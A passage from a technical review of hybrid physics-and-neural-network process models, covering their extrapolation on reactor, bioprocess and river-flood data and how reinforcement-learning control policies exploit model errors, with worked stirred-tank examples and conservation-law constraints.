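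A network that levels off at 350 kelvin underestimates the heat released at 370 kelvin by almost three quarters, so the model can predict that the tank cools when it actually heats up. Suppose that at 350 kelvin the reaction warms the mixture by 3 degrees a minute, the feed and jacket cool it by the same amount, and each degree above 350 adds 0.3 degrees a minute to the cooling. At 370 kelvin, with C_A unchanged, the cooling is 9 degrees a minute. The true reaction warms the mixture by 11.6 degrees a minute, so the tank heats up by 2.6 degrees a minute. In the model, the reaction still adds only 3 degrees a minute, so the predicted temperature falls by 6 degrees a minute.

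In the plant, heating exceeds cooling above about 360 kelvin, and the temperature then climbs until A runs low. The model does not predict this runaway. At low temperatures, the error is in the opposite direction. If k_NN stayed at its 320-kelvin value, it would be about six times too high at 300 kelvin, and the model might not predict that cold feed extinguishes the reaction.

A data-driven surrogate trained on the same records would have the same problem extrapolating in temperature, and also in flow and feed concentration. The hybrid avoids the problem for flow and feed concentration, but not for temperature, which matters most for a runaway reaction. An engineer who is confident of the Arrhenius equation can solve this by putting it in the mechanistic part and letting the network learn only what remains.

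### Why parallel hybrids gain less

A parallel hybrid corrects the physical model's output, which depends on everything that affects the plant. For the tank, the correction therefore has the same seven inputs as a surrogate, whereas k_NN has only one. A feed flow missing from the records is then a new input for both the network and the physical model.

Schweidtmann and colleagues describe ways around this. One is to use knowledge of the process to give the network fewer inputs. Suppose the only mistake in the tank's physical model is its formula for the reaction rate, and the true rate depends on C_A and T. Over a short time step, the resulting error depends on the same two quantities, so the network needs no other inputs. A new feed flow alone then does not take the network outside its training data. Over a long step, the flow changes C_A and T, so two inputs are no longer enough.

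A hybrid model can also predict correctly outside its training data if its network uses an extra measurement, such as a spectrum of the mixture, which may stay within its training range even when the operating conditions do not. This helps with monitoring a real plant but is little use in a training environment, where there is no mixture to measure and the model would have to simulate the spectrum too. Another option is to weight the physical model's and the network's predictions by their expected accuracy, so that the physical model dominates where there is little data.

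An early experiment supports the preference for serial models. Van Can, Hellinga and colleagues (1996), in *Strategy for dynamic process modeling based on neural networks in macroscopic balances*, modelled and controlled a real pressure vessel. Their serial hybrid outperformed a black-box model, which needed much more data, and a parallel hybrid, which extrapolated poorly. They concluded that the data need to cover only the inputs and outputs of the poorly known terms, because the model extrapolates through the well-known terms.

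In *Understanding and applying the extrapolation properties of serial gray‐box models* (1998), Van Can, Te Braake and colleagues related different types of extrapolation to different parts of a serial model. They used real data on the enzymatic conversion of penicillin G, which depends on acidity. They judged the serial approach especially useful for calculating optimal operating conditions, a task similar to training a policy.

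### What the theory guarantees

A larger plant may need several networks, one for each poorly understood step, connected by equations in the same way as the steps of the process. Andreas Schuppert called these structured hybrid models, and he and Bernold Fiedler worked out their theory. The central result, as Samadi and colleagues restate it, applies when the model's parts form a tree, with each output feeding into one later part. If the whole model has n inputs and the network with the most inputs has d, then data clustered around a d-dimensional surface are enough to determine every unknown function, even if n is much larger than d.

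A small example shows why. Suppose that

y = a(x_1) + b(x_2)

where both inputs run from 0 to 1 and the functions a and b are unknown. Here n is 2 and d is 1. Suppose also that x_1 and x_2 have always been nearly equal, so the records form a narrow band along the diagonal of a square. A black-box model has no data near the corner where x_1 is 0 and x_2 is 1.

The hybrid can learn a and b from small differences within the band. Where x_1 changes slightly and x_2 does not, the change in y gives the slope of a at that point. Small changes in x_2 with x_1 fixed give the slope of b in the same way. Adding up the slopes along the band yields both functions over their whole range, apart from a constant that cancels in the sum. The model can then predict y in the empty corner. It still can't predict y for x_1 = 1.2, because that value is outside the range of x_1 over which a is known.

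The method fails if the band shrinks to a line, because the two inputs then always move together and only their joint effect can be determined from the records. The data must therefore lie densely *around* the surface, and measurement noise distorts the slopes more as the band narrows. Plant records often form a narrow band because control systems move several inputs together. Samadi and colleagues point out that data from uncontrolled systems, such as hospital records, mostly do not.

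A version of the theory for yes-or-no data treats every case missing from the training data as extrapolation, because it lies outside the convex hull. In one example, nine inputs feed three networks, three inputs each, and a fourth network combines the results. A table of all possible inputs has 2⁹ = 512 entries, but the four networks' tables have only 8 each, or 32 in total. The method classified cases better than four standard learning algorithms, given that the assumed structure was correct.

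Schuppert's *Structured hybrid modelling* gives three conditions for extrapolation. The model's structure must match that of the real process, the dimension of the data must be reducible, and measurements of the overall process must be enough to identify the model. The last condition can fail even for the single tank, because an engineer with only temperature readings cannot tell an error in the heat of reaction from an error in the reaction rate.

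### Tests on simulated reactors

Lovelett, Avalos and Kevrekidis (2019), in *Partial observations and conservation laws*, tested a serial hybrid and a black-box network on a pattern of inputs that was not in their training data. Each model learned from 500 readings, taken one second apart, of a simulated stirred tank in which an enzyme converts a substrate. The amount of enzyme in the feed varied in random steps during training. For the test, it rose and fell in waves of increasing frequency. Both models followed the slow waves about equally well, but the hybrid stayed closer to the simulated tank on the fast ones, where the black box made systematic errors. The pattern was new even if the individual enzyme levels were not, and a reinforcement-learning policy also produces input patterns that no operator has used.

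*Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* includes a test at a temperature outside the training range. The training data were two simulated batches of 25 noisy readings each, each at either 55 or 60 degrees Celsius, and the test batch ran at 70. In this test, mentioned earlier, the hybrid's error was less than a twentieth of either data-driven model's.

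Unlike r = k_NN(T) C_A, the hybrid included the Arrhenius equation for the step that consumes the raw material, so the equation supplied part of the effect of the extra ten degrees. The network supplied the concentration of radicals, which also changes with temperature, so it had to extrapolate too. It succeeded, but the published error is for a single test recipe, which is little evidence of how often a network would succeed.

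The same work tested extrapolation in time. The models learned from the first ten of 25 readings in one batch and predicted the rest. The hybrid followed the true curve closely, while both data-driven models predicted too much conversion. This was easier than it would be in practice because the simulation's rate constants depended only on temperature, so it left out the gel effect, which changes the reaction late in a batch. Ten early readings from a real reactor would show little of that effect, so the network would have no basis for predicting it.

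Penalizing violations of physical equations during training may also help. *A Physics-Informed Neural Network (PINN) framework for generic bioreactor modelling* (2025) found that physics-informed networks extrapolated better than conventional ones, especially with very sparse data, and were about as accurate as hybrid models.

### Microbial growth: mostly held-out data

Results on measurements from real cultures are less favourable. *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling* (Hur, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on 11 sets of bacterial growth curves. Each model had to predict a whole curve from conditions such as temperature and acidity. The neural models had the same input stage but differed in how much growth theory they contained.

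The test curves were a random 15 percent of each set, so this part of the study measured accuracy on held-out data. In the selected results below, R² is the share of the variation a model explains. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the average.

| Model | Use of growth equations | Mean R² |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid built on a fixed growth curve | Formula plus a small learned correction | 0.09 |
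| Average of the training curves | None | 0.16 |
| Plain neural network | None | 0.17 |
| Hybrid with two growth equations | Equations plus a small learned correction | 0.34 |
| Recurrent neural network | None | 0.49 |
| Physics-informed network | Penalty during training | 0.50 |
| Plain network, pre-trained on simulated curves | Source of extra training data | 0.52 |
| Hybrid with four growth equations | Equations with learned parameters and a small correction | 0.52 |

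Two of the hybrids performed worse than a recurrent network with no physics, and one of those also performed worse than an average of the training curves. The best hybrid in the table outperformed the recurrent network by 0.03, a small difference compared with the standard deviation of about 0.25 for each model. A variant with explicit temperature and acidity effects reached 0.55, but only on the seven data sets suited to it.

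The choice of data may also have favoured the hybrids. Before the comparison, Hur and colleagues removed every curve that a standard growth model could not fit reasonably well, and the best hybrids were built from the same type of model.

The plain network that did as well as the best hybrid was pre-trained on thousands of curves simulated with growth equations, then trained on the real data. Pre-training on random smooth curves did not bring the same benefit, so the improvement came from the biology in the simulations. On data like these, the equations were about as useful for generating training examples as they were inside the model.

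Hur and colleagues also tested true extrapolation by training the hybrid with four equations on one data set and using it to predict another. Its mean R² fell from 0.57 within a set to 0.11 across sets, and was only about 0.2 even between two sets of *E. coli* data. The form of the equations may well apply to all these bacteria, but the values that the model learned for one culture did not fit another. They did not report the same test for a data-driven model, so it is unclear whether one would have done worse.

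### Floods: extrapolation with real data

The largest test on real measurements comes from hydrology, where models predict a river's flow from rainfall and other weather data. Like the tank, a river basin obeys a mass balance, so water that enters must flow out, evaporate or remain in storage. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model for extrapolation*, used 34 years of records from each of 531 basins in the United States. For each basin they estimated the five-year flood, a flow the river exceeds in about one year out of five. They trained the models only on years that stayed below this flow and tested them on years that exceeded it.

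The study compared three models. The data-driven model was an LSTM, a recurrent network that retains information about past inputs. The physical model, HBV, represents a basin as a few connected buckets that fill with rain and drain at set rates. In the hybrid, an LSTM supplied the parameters for 16 copies of HBV running in parallel.

The standard score for river models works like R², with 1 for a perfect prediction. Over the whole test period, the median score was 0.75 for the LSTM, 0.71 for the hybrid and 0.64 for HBV. Most days in those years had ordinary flows, so these scores mostly measure accuracy on held-out days that resemble the training data.

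The flood peaks are the better test of extrapolation. The LSTM was slightly more accurate for floods that occur every five to 25 years. For rarer floods, the LSTM and the hybrid differed by less than the same model did when retrained from a different random start. For the rarest floods, all three models had errors close to 60 percent.

Even some of those peaks may have been no larger than flows in the training data. The LSTM and the hybrid were trained on all the basins together, but each basin had its own threshold, and a record flow for a dry basin can be ordinary for a wet one.

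The clearest cases of extrapolation are flows larger than the LSTM could output. Its final layer capped its predictions at about 84 millimetres of water a day over the basin's area, whatever the rainfall, but some of the observed floods exceeded 200. The hybrid's buckets have no such ceiling because they conserve water. The hybrid predicted higher peaks than the LSTM, and in a group of very wet basins in the Pacific Northwest it was more accurate for floods rarer than once in a century. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues note that they lowered the ceiling by deliberately excluding flood years from the training data, so the problem would be smaller in a model trained on all the data.

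The hybrid still underestimated the largest floods because of limits in its physics. The bucket model has no fast path for rain that runs straight off the surface, so water from a cloudburst drains through several buckets, which flattens the peak. The LSTM inside the hybrid could change one of the relevant parameters from day to day, but during intense storms that parameter was already at the edge of its permitted range. The missing path may also explain why the standalone LSTM did better than the hybrid in dry regions, where short, violent storms cause much of the runoff.

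Second, in some floods more water left the basin than the recorded rainfall had put in. The rain gauges may have missed some of the rain, or melting snow may have added water that the model's snow component did not reproduce. A model that conserves mass cannot produce the missing water. The LSTM does not have to conserve mass, so it can learn to compensate for rainfall readings that are regularly too low. In a plant with a faulty flow meter, exact balances would likewise carry the meter's error into every prediction.

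In an earlier case study, Acuña Espinoza and Loritz also found that hybrids could not outperform data-driven models of river flow. In their hybrids, the LSTM could compensate for a deficient physical part and keep the predicted flows accurate, so they advise against choosing between such hybrids on the accuracy of the flow predictions alone. A hybrid used as a training environment can therefore match the plant's records while its physical equations are wrong, and the error may appear only when the policy leaves the conditions in which the network learned to compensate.

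## How does a reinforcement-learning policy exploit errors in a plant model?

A policy exploits a model when it uses the model's errors to gain reward in a way that worsens its performance on the plant. Ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithms can produce such policies, because the return alone does not show whether an increase comes from better control or from a wrong prediction.

A policy can exploit the hybrid tank model from the previous section, whose network levels off at 350 kelvin, the edge of the plant's records. At that temperature, heating and cooling balance at 3 degrees a minute. Suppose that the reward includes the cost of cooling and that the tank must stay below 360 kelvin. Training can then go as follows:

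1. The policy tries many actions. One of them is a warmer jacket, which saves money and halves the cooling at 350 kelvin to 1.5 degrees a minute.
2. In the model, the tank warms to 355 kelvin and settles there, because each extra degree adds 0.3 degrees a minute to the cooling while the reaction's heat stays the same. The return rises and no limit is broken, so training makes the action more likely.
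3. The simulated tank now spends its time at 355 kelvin, where the plant has no records. From here on, the algorithm compares policies by predictions that nobody has ever checked.
4. Each prediction is the starting point for the next, so an error at one step carries over into the rest of the rollout.

On the plant, the reaction at 355 kelvin heats the mixture by 4.3 degrees a minute, while cooling lowers its temperature by only 3 degrees a minute. With the warmer jacket, heating exceeds cooling by more than a degree a minute at every temperature from 350 kelvin up. If the concentration of A hardly changes, the tank passes its 360-kelvin limit after about seven and a half minutes and keeps getting hotter until A runs low.

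### Choosing the best of many

Part of the effect occurs even without new temperatures or long rollouts. Suppose that 100 policies would all earn a return of 10 on the plant, and that the model's estimate of each return has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of the 100 errors is about 2.5 on average, so the policy with the highest estimate appears to earn about 12.5. The individual estimates are unbiased, but selecting the highest one introduces a bias that grows with the number of policies compared. The highest estimate would average about 13.9 among 10,000 policies and 14.9 among a million.

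Choosing the policy with the highest estimate does no harm here because all the policies are equally good, but it does when the model is less reliable for some policies than for others. Suppose that 90 policies stay near the recorded conditions and have a true value of 10, and that the model's estimates for them have errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The other 10 policies leave those conditions and have a true value of 8, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 3. The highest estimate is then about 10.5 among the 90 and about 12.6 among the 10. About nine times out of ten, the policy with the highest estimate overall is one of the 10 worse ones.

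Real algorithms don't draw independent policies from a list. Many of them change one policy gradually, in the direction that raises its return. The return in the model is the true return plus an error,

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + e(π)

where π is the policy, so the algorithm climbs the slope of the sum. It stops only where any further gain from the error would cost as much in true return. Near the records the error is usually small and flat. If it rises steeply outside them, the climb leads away from the data.

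### Why a low average error is no protection

Engineers normally fit a model by minimising its average prediction error over the recorded data. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) points out that a policy's performance depends instead on the worst errors along the trajectories it finds. Suppose that a model's temperature prediction is off by 20 degrees in the 1 percent of records where the tank is hot, and by 0.1 degrees in the rest. The average error is only 0.3 degrees, but a policy that keeps the tank hot encounters the 20-degree error at every step. If the records contain no hot conditions, the average does not include that error.

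Dann and colleagues propose to fit the model so that its largest error in any policy's value is as small as possible:

min over M̂ of max over π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the real system M, and V_π(M̂) is its value in the model M̂. Finding the policy with the largest gap between these values is provably equivalent to a reinforcement-learning problem whose reward is a measure of the model's error at each step, so an algorithm that is good at finding rewards is also good at finding the model's errors. In experiments on simulated control tasks, the new objective cut prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. However, it requires fresh data from the real system where the model is wrong, and in a plant, those may be conditions that no operator wants to create.

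Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, give an inequality for how much of an improvement in the model survives on the real system:

η_new − η_old ≥ (η̃_new − η̃_old) − |η_new − η̃_new| − |η_old − η̃_old|

The true returns of the new and old policies are η_new and η_old, and the tilde marks their returns in the model. If the old policy is the plant's existing controller, engineers have records of its performance and can use them to keep the last term small. They have no such records for the new policy. In the example with 100 equal policies, if the existing controller also has a true return of 10 and the model estimates it exactly, the improvement in the model is 2.5. The error for the new policy is also 2.5, so the guaranteed improvement is zero.

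### Errors that accumulate over a rollout

Suppose that each prediction adds a new error e, and that the model multiplies any existing error by a factor L at every step. After h steps the total is

e (1 + L + L² + … + L^(h−1))

With e = 0.01 and 90 steps, the total is 0.1 if L is 0.9, 0.9 if L is 1, and 4.4 if L is 1.03. A model that is very accurate one step ahead can therefore be too inaccurate to use after 90 steps.

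This happened with models of a sewage works in Agtrup, Denmark, which doses metal salts to bind dissolved phosphate into solids. *Deep Learning Based Simulators for the Phosphorus Removal Process Control* (Mohammadi, Stokholm-Bjerregaard and colleagues, 2024) describes six kinds of data-driven model, fitted to 19 months of plant records to build a simulator for training a dosing policy. They ranged from simple linear models to Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. All were more than 97 percent accurate on the test data, but high accuracy was easier to reach because the plant logs a value every two minutes and the phosphate concentration often changes little in that time.

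Mohammadi and colleagues then ran each model on its own predictions for three hours, from four starting points in different seasons. The linear models and the LSTM drifted towards a constant concentration. The Transformer-type models kept fluctuating but were often wrong, and one of them swung far beyond the real concentrations. No model was best throughout, and none reproduced sudden changes, some of which may have been sensor faults. These runs used the plant's actual doses, so the models failed even without a policy trying new doses.

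Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues later reduced the problem in *Multi-Step Simulation Improvement for Time Series Using Exogenous State Variables*. Instead of predicting outside influences, such as wastewater flow and temperature, they gave the model recorded values at every step. Over simulated days of 720 steps, this cut the mean squared error by 55 percent compared with a model that lacked those variables. The method suits a training environment as long as the policy cannot affect the recorded quantities. The phosphate concentration must still come from the model's own predictions, because it depends on the doses.

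### A formal definition

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation in terms of how models rank policies. A transition model gives the probabilities of the next state for every state and action. Let J_T(π) be the expected return of policy π under transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable, for a given reward and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

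J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

This means that some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders under the two models. If T is the plant and T′ the training environment, an algorithm that chooses between them by training return picks the worse policy. The 100 equal policies above don't meet the definition, because none of them is better than another on the plant. The group of 90 and 10 meets it whenever a policy worth 8 has a higher estimate than one worth 10.

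By the main theorem, exploitation is unavoidable on large sets of policies unless all the policies have the same return under one of the models or the same ranking under both. A set is large if it contains some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities differ only slightly from that policy's. The set of all policies that choose their actions from the current state is large in this sense. The nearly optimal policies among them also form a large set, so restricting the search to good policies does not prevent exploitation.

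The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises the return in one model and lowers it in the other, the policies before and after it form a misranked pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the two models must rank all policies the same way.

The theorem does not cover finite sets, such as a shortlist of five candidate controllers. An earlier result shows that, under mild conditions, every finite set of policies allows an imperfect reward function that turns some differences into ties but never reverses an order. No such guarantee exists for transition models. In the counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step, one earns nothing, and a third always falls in between, so every transition model ranks them correctly and without ties. The conditions that would guarantee an imperfect but safe model for a shortlist are not yet known.

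"Exploitable" is also a weak charge. One misranked pair is enough, even if the two policies are almost equally good and training never compares them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* therefore adds a relaxed definition, in which two models are ε-exploitable only if they disagree about some pair by more than ε in both directions:

J_T(π) − J_T(π′) > ε and J_T′(π′) − J_T′(π) > ε

### The simulation lemma and the safe horizon

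Whether a model can be ε-exploitable depends on how far its one-step errors can shift a policy's return. The simulation lemma, a standard result from 2002, puts a limit on this shift. Suppose that the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the two models place on different next states, over all states and actions. Let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter at discount factor γ. The sharpest form of the lemma, which Lobel and Parr proved in 2024, is then

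|J_T(π) − J_T′(π)| ≤ h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

for every policy π.

A plant that can trip, meaning that it shuts down automatically, reaches this limit exactly. Suppose that the plant earns 1 at every step while it runs, trips with probability δ at each step, and earns nothing afterwards. A model without the trip predicts a return of h. The true return is

1 / (1 − γ(1 − δ)) = h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and each step carries a 1 percent chance of a trip that ends the reward. A model that omits trips predicts a return of 100, but the expected return on the real plant is about 50.

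The lemma leads to a safe horizon. If two models are ε-exploitable, their estimates for the two policies must differ by more than 2ε in total, so the difference for at least one policy exceeds ε. That is impossible when the lemma's limit is ε or less. Solving for h gives

H(ε, δ) = [ 1 + ε + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2

and no two policies can be misranked by more than ε as long as h is at most H. For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. A simpler but stricter rule, h < √(ε/δ), gives 10. An effective horizon of 60 steps, the length of an episode in PC-Gym's tank, would require a δ of less than 0.0003.

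These results assume finitely many states and actions, so they are of little use for a model like the tank's equations, which have continuous temperatures and no randomness. If the plant moves to 350.0 kelvin and the model predicts 350.1, their probability distributions over the next state do not overlap, so δ is 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to 1 + ε steps, even though the prediction is excellent for practical purposes. For continuous systems, Dann and colleagues recommend measures that account for the distance between predicted states. δ is also a maximum over all states, including those that no sensible policy would reach. The formula is more useful for showing how quickly the tolerable error shrinks as the horizon grows than for certifying a plant model.

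### A simulator trained on flawless walking

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on failures missing from the data. Singh rebuilt a published simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. One recurrent network predicts the robot's next state from its last 32 states and joint commands, 50 times a second. A second network predicts whether the robot has fallen. The available data covered 200 seconds (10,000 rows) of simulated trotting on flat ground and contained no falls.

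Singh trained policies in three simulators built from these data and then tested them in a separate physics model of the robot. The policies fell in all 80 test episodes, although at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes in their own simulators had ended in a fall. The original developers' policy, used as a check on the physics model, fell there in only one of 80 episodes.

The returns did not indicate which policies would fall in the physics episodes. The policies earned between 3.8 and 5.1 in the three new simulators, while a policy trained in the developers' released simulator earned 2.1 but fell in only 10 percent of its physics episodes. Part of the difference in returns may come from a penalty for model uncertainty, which the new simulators lacked.

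Singh found two related causes of the failures. First, the failed policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the released simulator. Second, the simulators predicted at most 12 percent of falls, even when given the true motion leading up to them.

More accurate predictions did not produce better policies. Singh fine-tuned the released simulator on data from the physics model and tested 18 of the resulting copies. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but 13 produced policies that failed. In a separate comparison, a simulator trained only on true past states had 10 percent less error one step ahead than one trained on its own rollouts, but twice the error after 100 steps and five times as much after 368.

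The missing falls may not fully explain why the policies failed to walk. Singh also trained simulators on six million steps from the physics model, including noisy and random motion, and still got no policy that walked. He attributes this partly to two mistakes in his training setup. The audit covered one robot and one gait, with no hardware tests, and he trained each policy only briefly.

### Plant records without trips or runaways

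The records of a well-run plant may contain no trips (automatic shutdowns). A data-driven surrogate trained on those records has no examples from which to learn when a trip occurs, and the simplest way to fit the data is to predict that the plant always keeps running. The simulated plant then never shuts down, so the policy is not penalized for conditions that would shut down the real one.

Engineers can partly fix this by adding a rule that ends the episode and applies a large penalty as soon as the simulated temperature passes its limit. But in the tank example the simulated temperature settles at 355 kelvin, so a penalty at 360 kelvin never applies, and the policy still causes a runaway in the real tank. The model has to be accurate about the conditions that lead to the limit as well as about the limit itself.

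The robot's failure rate is a poor guide to failure rates in plants. A trotting robot can fall within a fraction of a second of a bad command, while many plants respond slowly and return to a steady state by themselves. Operators and automatic shutdown systems also have time to step in. An exothermic reactor close to runaway is more like the robot, because small errors grow quickly.

### A dosing policy that only its simulator has tested

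The group that modelled the Danish sewage works later trained policies in an improved version of its LSTM simulator. In *Application of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms in Optimizing Wastewater Treatment with Time Delays* (Mohammadi, Ortiz-Arroyo and colleagues, 2024), the policy controlled two chemicals, an iron salt and an aluminium salt. The reward combined their cost, the tax on discharged phosphorus and a penalty that rises steeply with the phosphate concentration. In the same simulator it was trained in, the best policy reduced phosphorus emissions by 36 percent and total costs by 9 percent compared with the plant's existing controller.

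The costs, which correspond to about one day, show how much depends on that simulator:

| Cost in Danish kroner | Existing controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Iron salt | 149 | 807 |
| Aluminium salt | 354 | 267 |
| Phosphorus tax | 2,421 | 1,579 |
| Total | 2,925 | 2,653 |

The policy used more than five times as much iron as the plant had used. It spent 570 kroner more on chemicals and saved 842 kroner in tax, but the full tax saving depends on the extra iron removing as much phosphorus as the LSTM predicts. If the real saving were less than about two thirds of the predicted one, the policy would cost more than the controller it is meant to replace.

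Plant records do not reliably show how an extra dose affects phosphate. The existing controller raises the dose when phosphate rises, so high doses and high phosphate occur together in the data, and a network can easily misjudge the effect. The comparison also put the existing controller at a disadvantage. Mohammadi and colleagues could not run it in the simulator, so they replayed its historical doses, which did not respond to the simulated concentrations.

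This does not prove that the policy exploits the model. More iron does remove more phosphate, and the policy might work well at Agtrup. But the policy would score well in this test whether it had found a real improvement or an error in the LSTM, and only data from the plant could show which. In their first study of the simulators, Mohammadi and colleagues suggested hybrid models as one way to stop errors from accumulating.

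## Which impossible behaviours do built-in physical laws rule out, and which errors remain?

Hard constraints exclude predictions that break a physical law, but not predictions that are wrong and still obey it. For the stirred tank, the errors divide as follows:

| Error in the model | Example | Structure that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Created mass | More product than the feed can supply | Material balances that share one reaction rate |
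| Created energy | A temperature that the reaction's heat cannot reach | An energy balance with the same rate |
| Negative concentration | Less than zero A left in the tank | A rate that falls to zero with the reactant |
| Conversion beyond equilibrium | 95 percent where the limit is 80 | A rate that includes the equilibrium constant |
| Response in the wrong direction | A reaction that slows down when heated | Sign constraints on the network |
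| Wrong but possible rate | Too little heat at 370 kelvin | None |
| Missing mechanism | A by-product or a fouled wall | None |

The calculations below use Skogestad's tank, where liquid stays for V/F = 9 minutes on average, but with a feed of 1 mole of A per litre unless stated otherwise.

### Created mass

Divided by the volume, the tank's balance for A contains −r and its balance for B contains +r, so adding the two cancels the reaction rate:

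d(C_A + C_B)/dt = (F/V)[C_Af − (C_A + C_B)]

If the flow and the feed concentration are constant, the solution is

C_A + C_B = C_Af + (S_0 − C_Af) e^(−Ft/V)

where S_0 is the sum at the start. The sum therefore approaches the feed concentration, and after about 41 minutes only 1 percent of the initial difference is left. The network's output has no influence on this, however absurd it is, because r does not appear in the equation.

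With a feed of 1 mole per litre, C_A and C_B must add up to 1 at steady state. A data-driven surrogate that predicts the two concentrations separately can output 0.05 for A and 1.1 for B, and training would favour a policy that produced this prediction. In the hybrid, a C_B of 1.1 would require a C_A of −0.1, so the balances rule it out only if the model also prevents negative concentrations.

The same cancellation works for larger sets of reactions. A reaction invariant is a weighted sum of amounts that no reaction can change, and a system with S substances and R independent reactions has S − R of them. *Concept and Applications of Extents in Chemical Reaction Systems* (Bonvin, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea to work by Asbjørnsen and Fjeld in 1970. One of the reactors in *Embedding Linear Equality Constraints in Probabilistic Neural Networks for Dynamic Modelling* has four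 substances and two reversible reactions, A + B ⇌ C and A + C ⇌ D. Its two invariants are C_B + C_C + C_D and C_A − C_B + C_D. The first reaction removes one A and one B, for example, which changes the second sum by −1 + 1 = 0. Flows in and out of a reactor still change these sums, so they stay constant only in a closed vessel.

A surrogate can also learn conservation from data. For the other reactor in the same work, a plain network trained on one simulated batch violated the mass balance by 0.12 on average, in scaled units. With 60 training batches, the violation fell to 0.014, about the same as for a network built to satisfy the law within a small tolerance. But the test batches came from the same range of random conditions as the training batches, so the result is weak evidence of how well the plain network would conserve mass under conditions that only a policy would create.

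### Created energy

The reaction rate also cancels from a combination of the energy balance and the balance for A. Let β = −ΔH/(ρ c_p), the number of degrees by which the liquid warms when one unit of A reacts. Multiplying the balance for A by β and adding it to the temperature equation gives

d(T + βC_A)/dt = (F/V)[T_f + βC_Af − (T + βC_A)] + (UA/(ρ c_p V))(T_c − T)

Skogestad's figures imply a β of about 20 degrees per kilomole per cubic metre. His original feed has a concentration of 10 and a temperature of 300 kelvin, so T_f + βC_Af is 500 kelvin. If the tank is hotter than its jacket, the last term is negative, so T + βC_A must settle below 500. As long as C_A is not negative, the hybrid therefore can't predict a steady temperature above 500 kelvin unless the jacket is hotter than that.

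*First Principles Invariants for Asymptotic Observers in Chemical Reactors* (Couenne, Jallut and Dochain, 2006) derives the general version from the balance of enthalpy, a measure of heat content that includes chemical energy. This version covers several reactions and allows heat capacity to vary, but assumes constant volume and pressure.

The accuracy of the temperature limit depends on the constants used to calculate it. If the engineer's figure for the heat of reaction is 10 percent too large, the limit rises from 500 to 520 kelvin. Even with correct constants, the limit is too high to prevent many accidents. If the tank must stay below 460 kelvin, a model can satisfy the energy balance exactly and still fail to predict that the tank will overheat.

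### Negative concentrations

The factor C_A in r = k_NN(T) C_A stops the reaction when A runs out, and the feed can then only raise the concentration of A.

A network that outputs the whole rate, r_NN(C_A, C_B, T), has no such restriction. The feed supplies 1/9 (about 0.111) moles of A per litre per minute. If the network's rate settles at 0.122, 10 percent more than the feed supplies, the tank reaches a steady state with C_A = −0.1 and C_B = 1.1. The model makes the same impossible prediction as before, even though it conserves mass exactly.

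In one of Lovelett and colleagues' models of a light-controlled bioreactor, neural networks supplied the growth and production rates without any formula. In another, the networks' outputs multiplied approximate formulas that fall to zero when the nutrient runs out, which guarantees that consumption stops. The two models had similar average errors, even with little training data, so comparing those errors would not reveal that the first model lacks this guarantee.

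A negative concentration can also come from the numerical solver. Suppose C_A and C_B are both 0.5, k is 2 per minute, and the solver uses Euler's method, which multiplies the current rate of change by the time step. In a one-minute step, the reaction removes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 mole of A per litre, while the flow adds only 0.06. The new values are −0.44 for A and 1.44 for B. The equations are correct and the concentrations still sum to 1, but the step is too long. A policy could earn reward from this error by heating the tank until k is large. With Euler's method, C_A can't go negative if (F/V + k) times the time step is at most 1, so shorter steps solve the problem.

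Enforcing conservation can make a predicted concentration negative. Suppose the concentrations of A and B must sum to 1, but a surrogate predicts 0.05 for A and 1.15 for B, which is 0.2 too high in total. The correction layer described earlier, which moves a prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the law, subtracts 0.1 from each, giving −0.05 for A and 1.05 for B.

*Surrogate-Assisted PINNs with Hard Constraints for Heterogeneous Catalytic Reactor Modeling* (2025) avoids this with a layer that conserves atoms and keeps values positive. In the tank, a network could output X, the fraction of the material that is B, restricted to between 0 and 1. The model would then set C_A = S(1 − X) and C_B = SX, where S is the sum from the conservation equation. It would have no reaction rate, but it would conserve mass and never predict a negative concentration.

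### Conversion beyond equilibrium

Now suppose the reaction is reversible with an equilibrium constant K of 4. At equilibrium there is four times as much B as A, and because the two add up to 1, C_B is 0.8. As long as K is 4, no catalyst, temperature controller or longer stay in the tank can convert more than 80 percent of the feed.

A model can conserve mass, keep all concentrations positive and still predict 95 percent conversion if its steady reaction rate is 0.95/9, or 0.106 moles per litre per minute. The form r = k_NN(T) C_A allows this rate when k_NN is about 2.1 per minute. Because the reward usually increases with the amount of product, training would strongly favour policies that reach the conditions in which the network outputs that value.

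The remedy is to write the rate as

r = k(T)(C_A − C_B/K)

with k positive. Above 80 percent conversion the bracket is negative, so the reaction runs backwards. At steady state, with θ = V/F,

C_B = θk / [1 + θk(1 + 1/K)]

For K = 4 this approaches 0.8 as k grows but never reaches it. The k that gave 95 percent now gives 77 percent.

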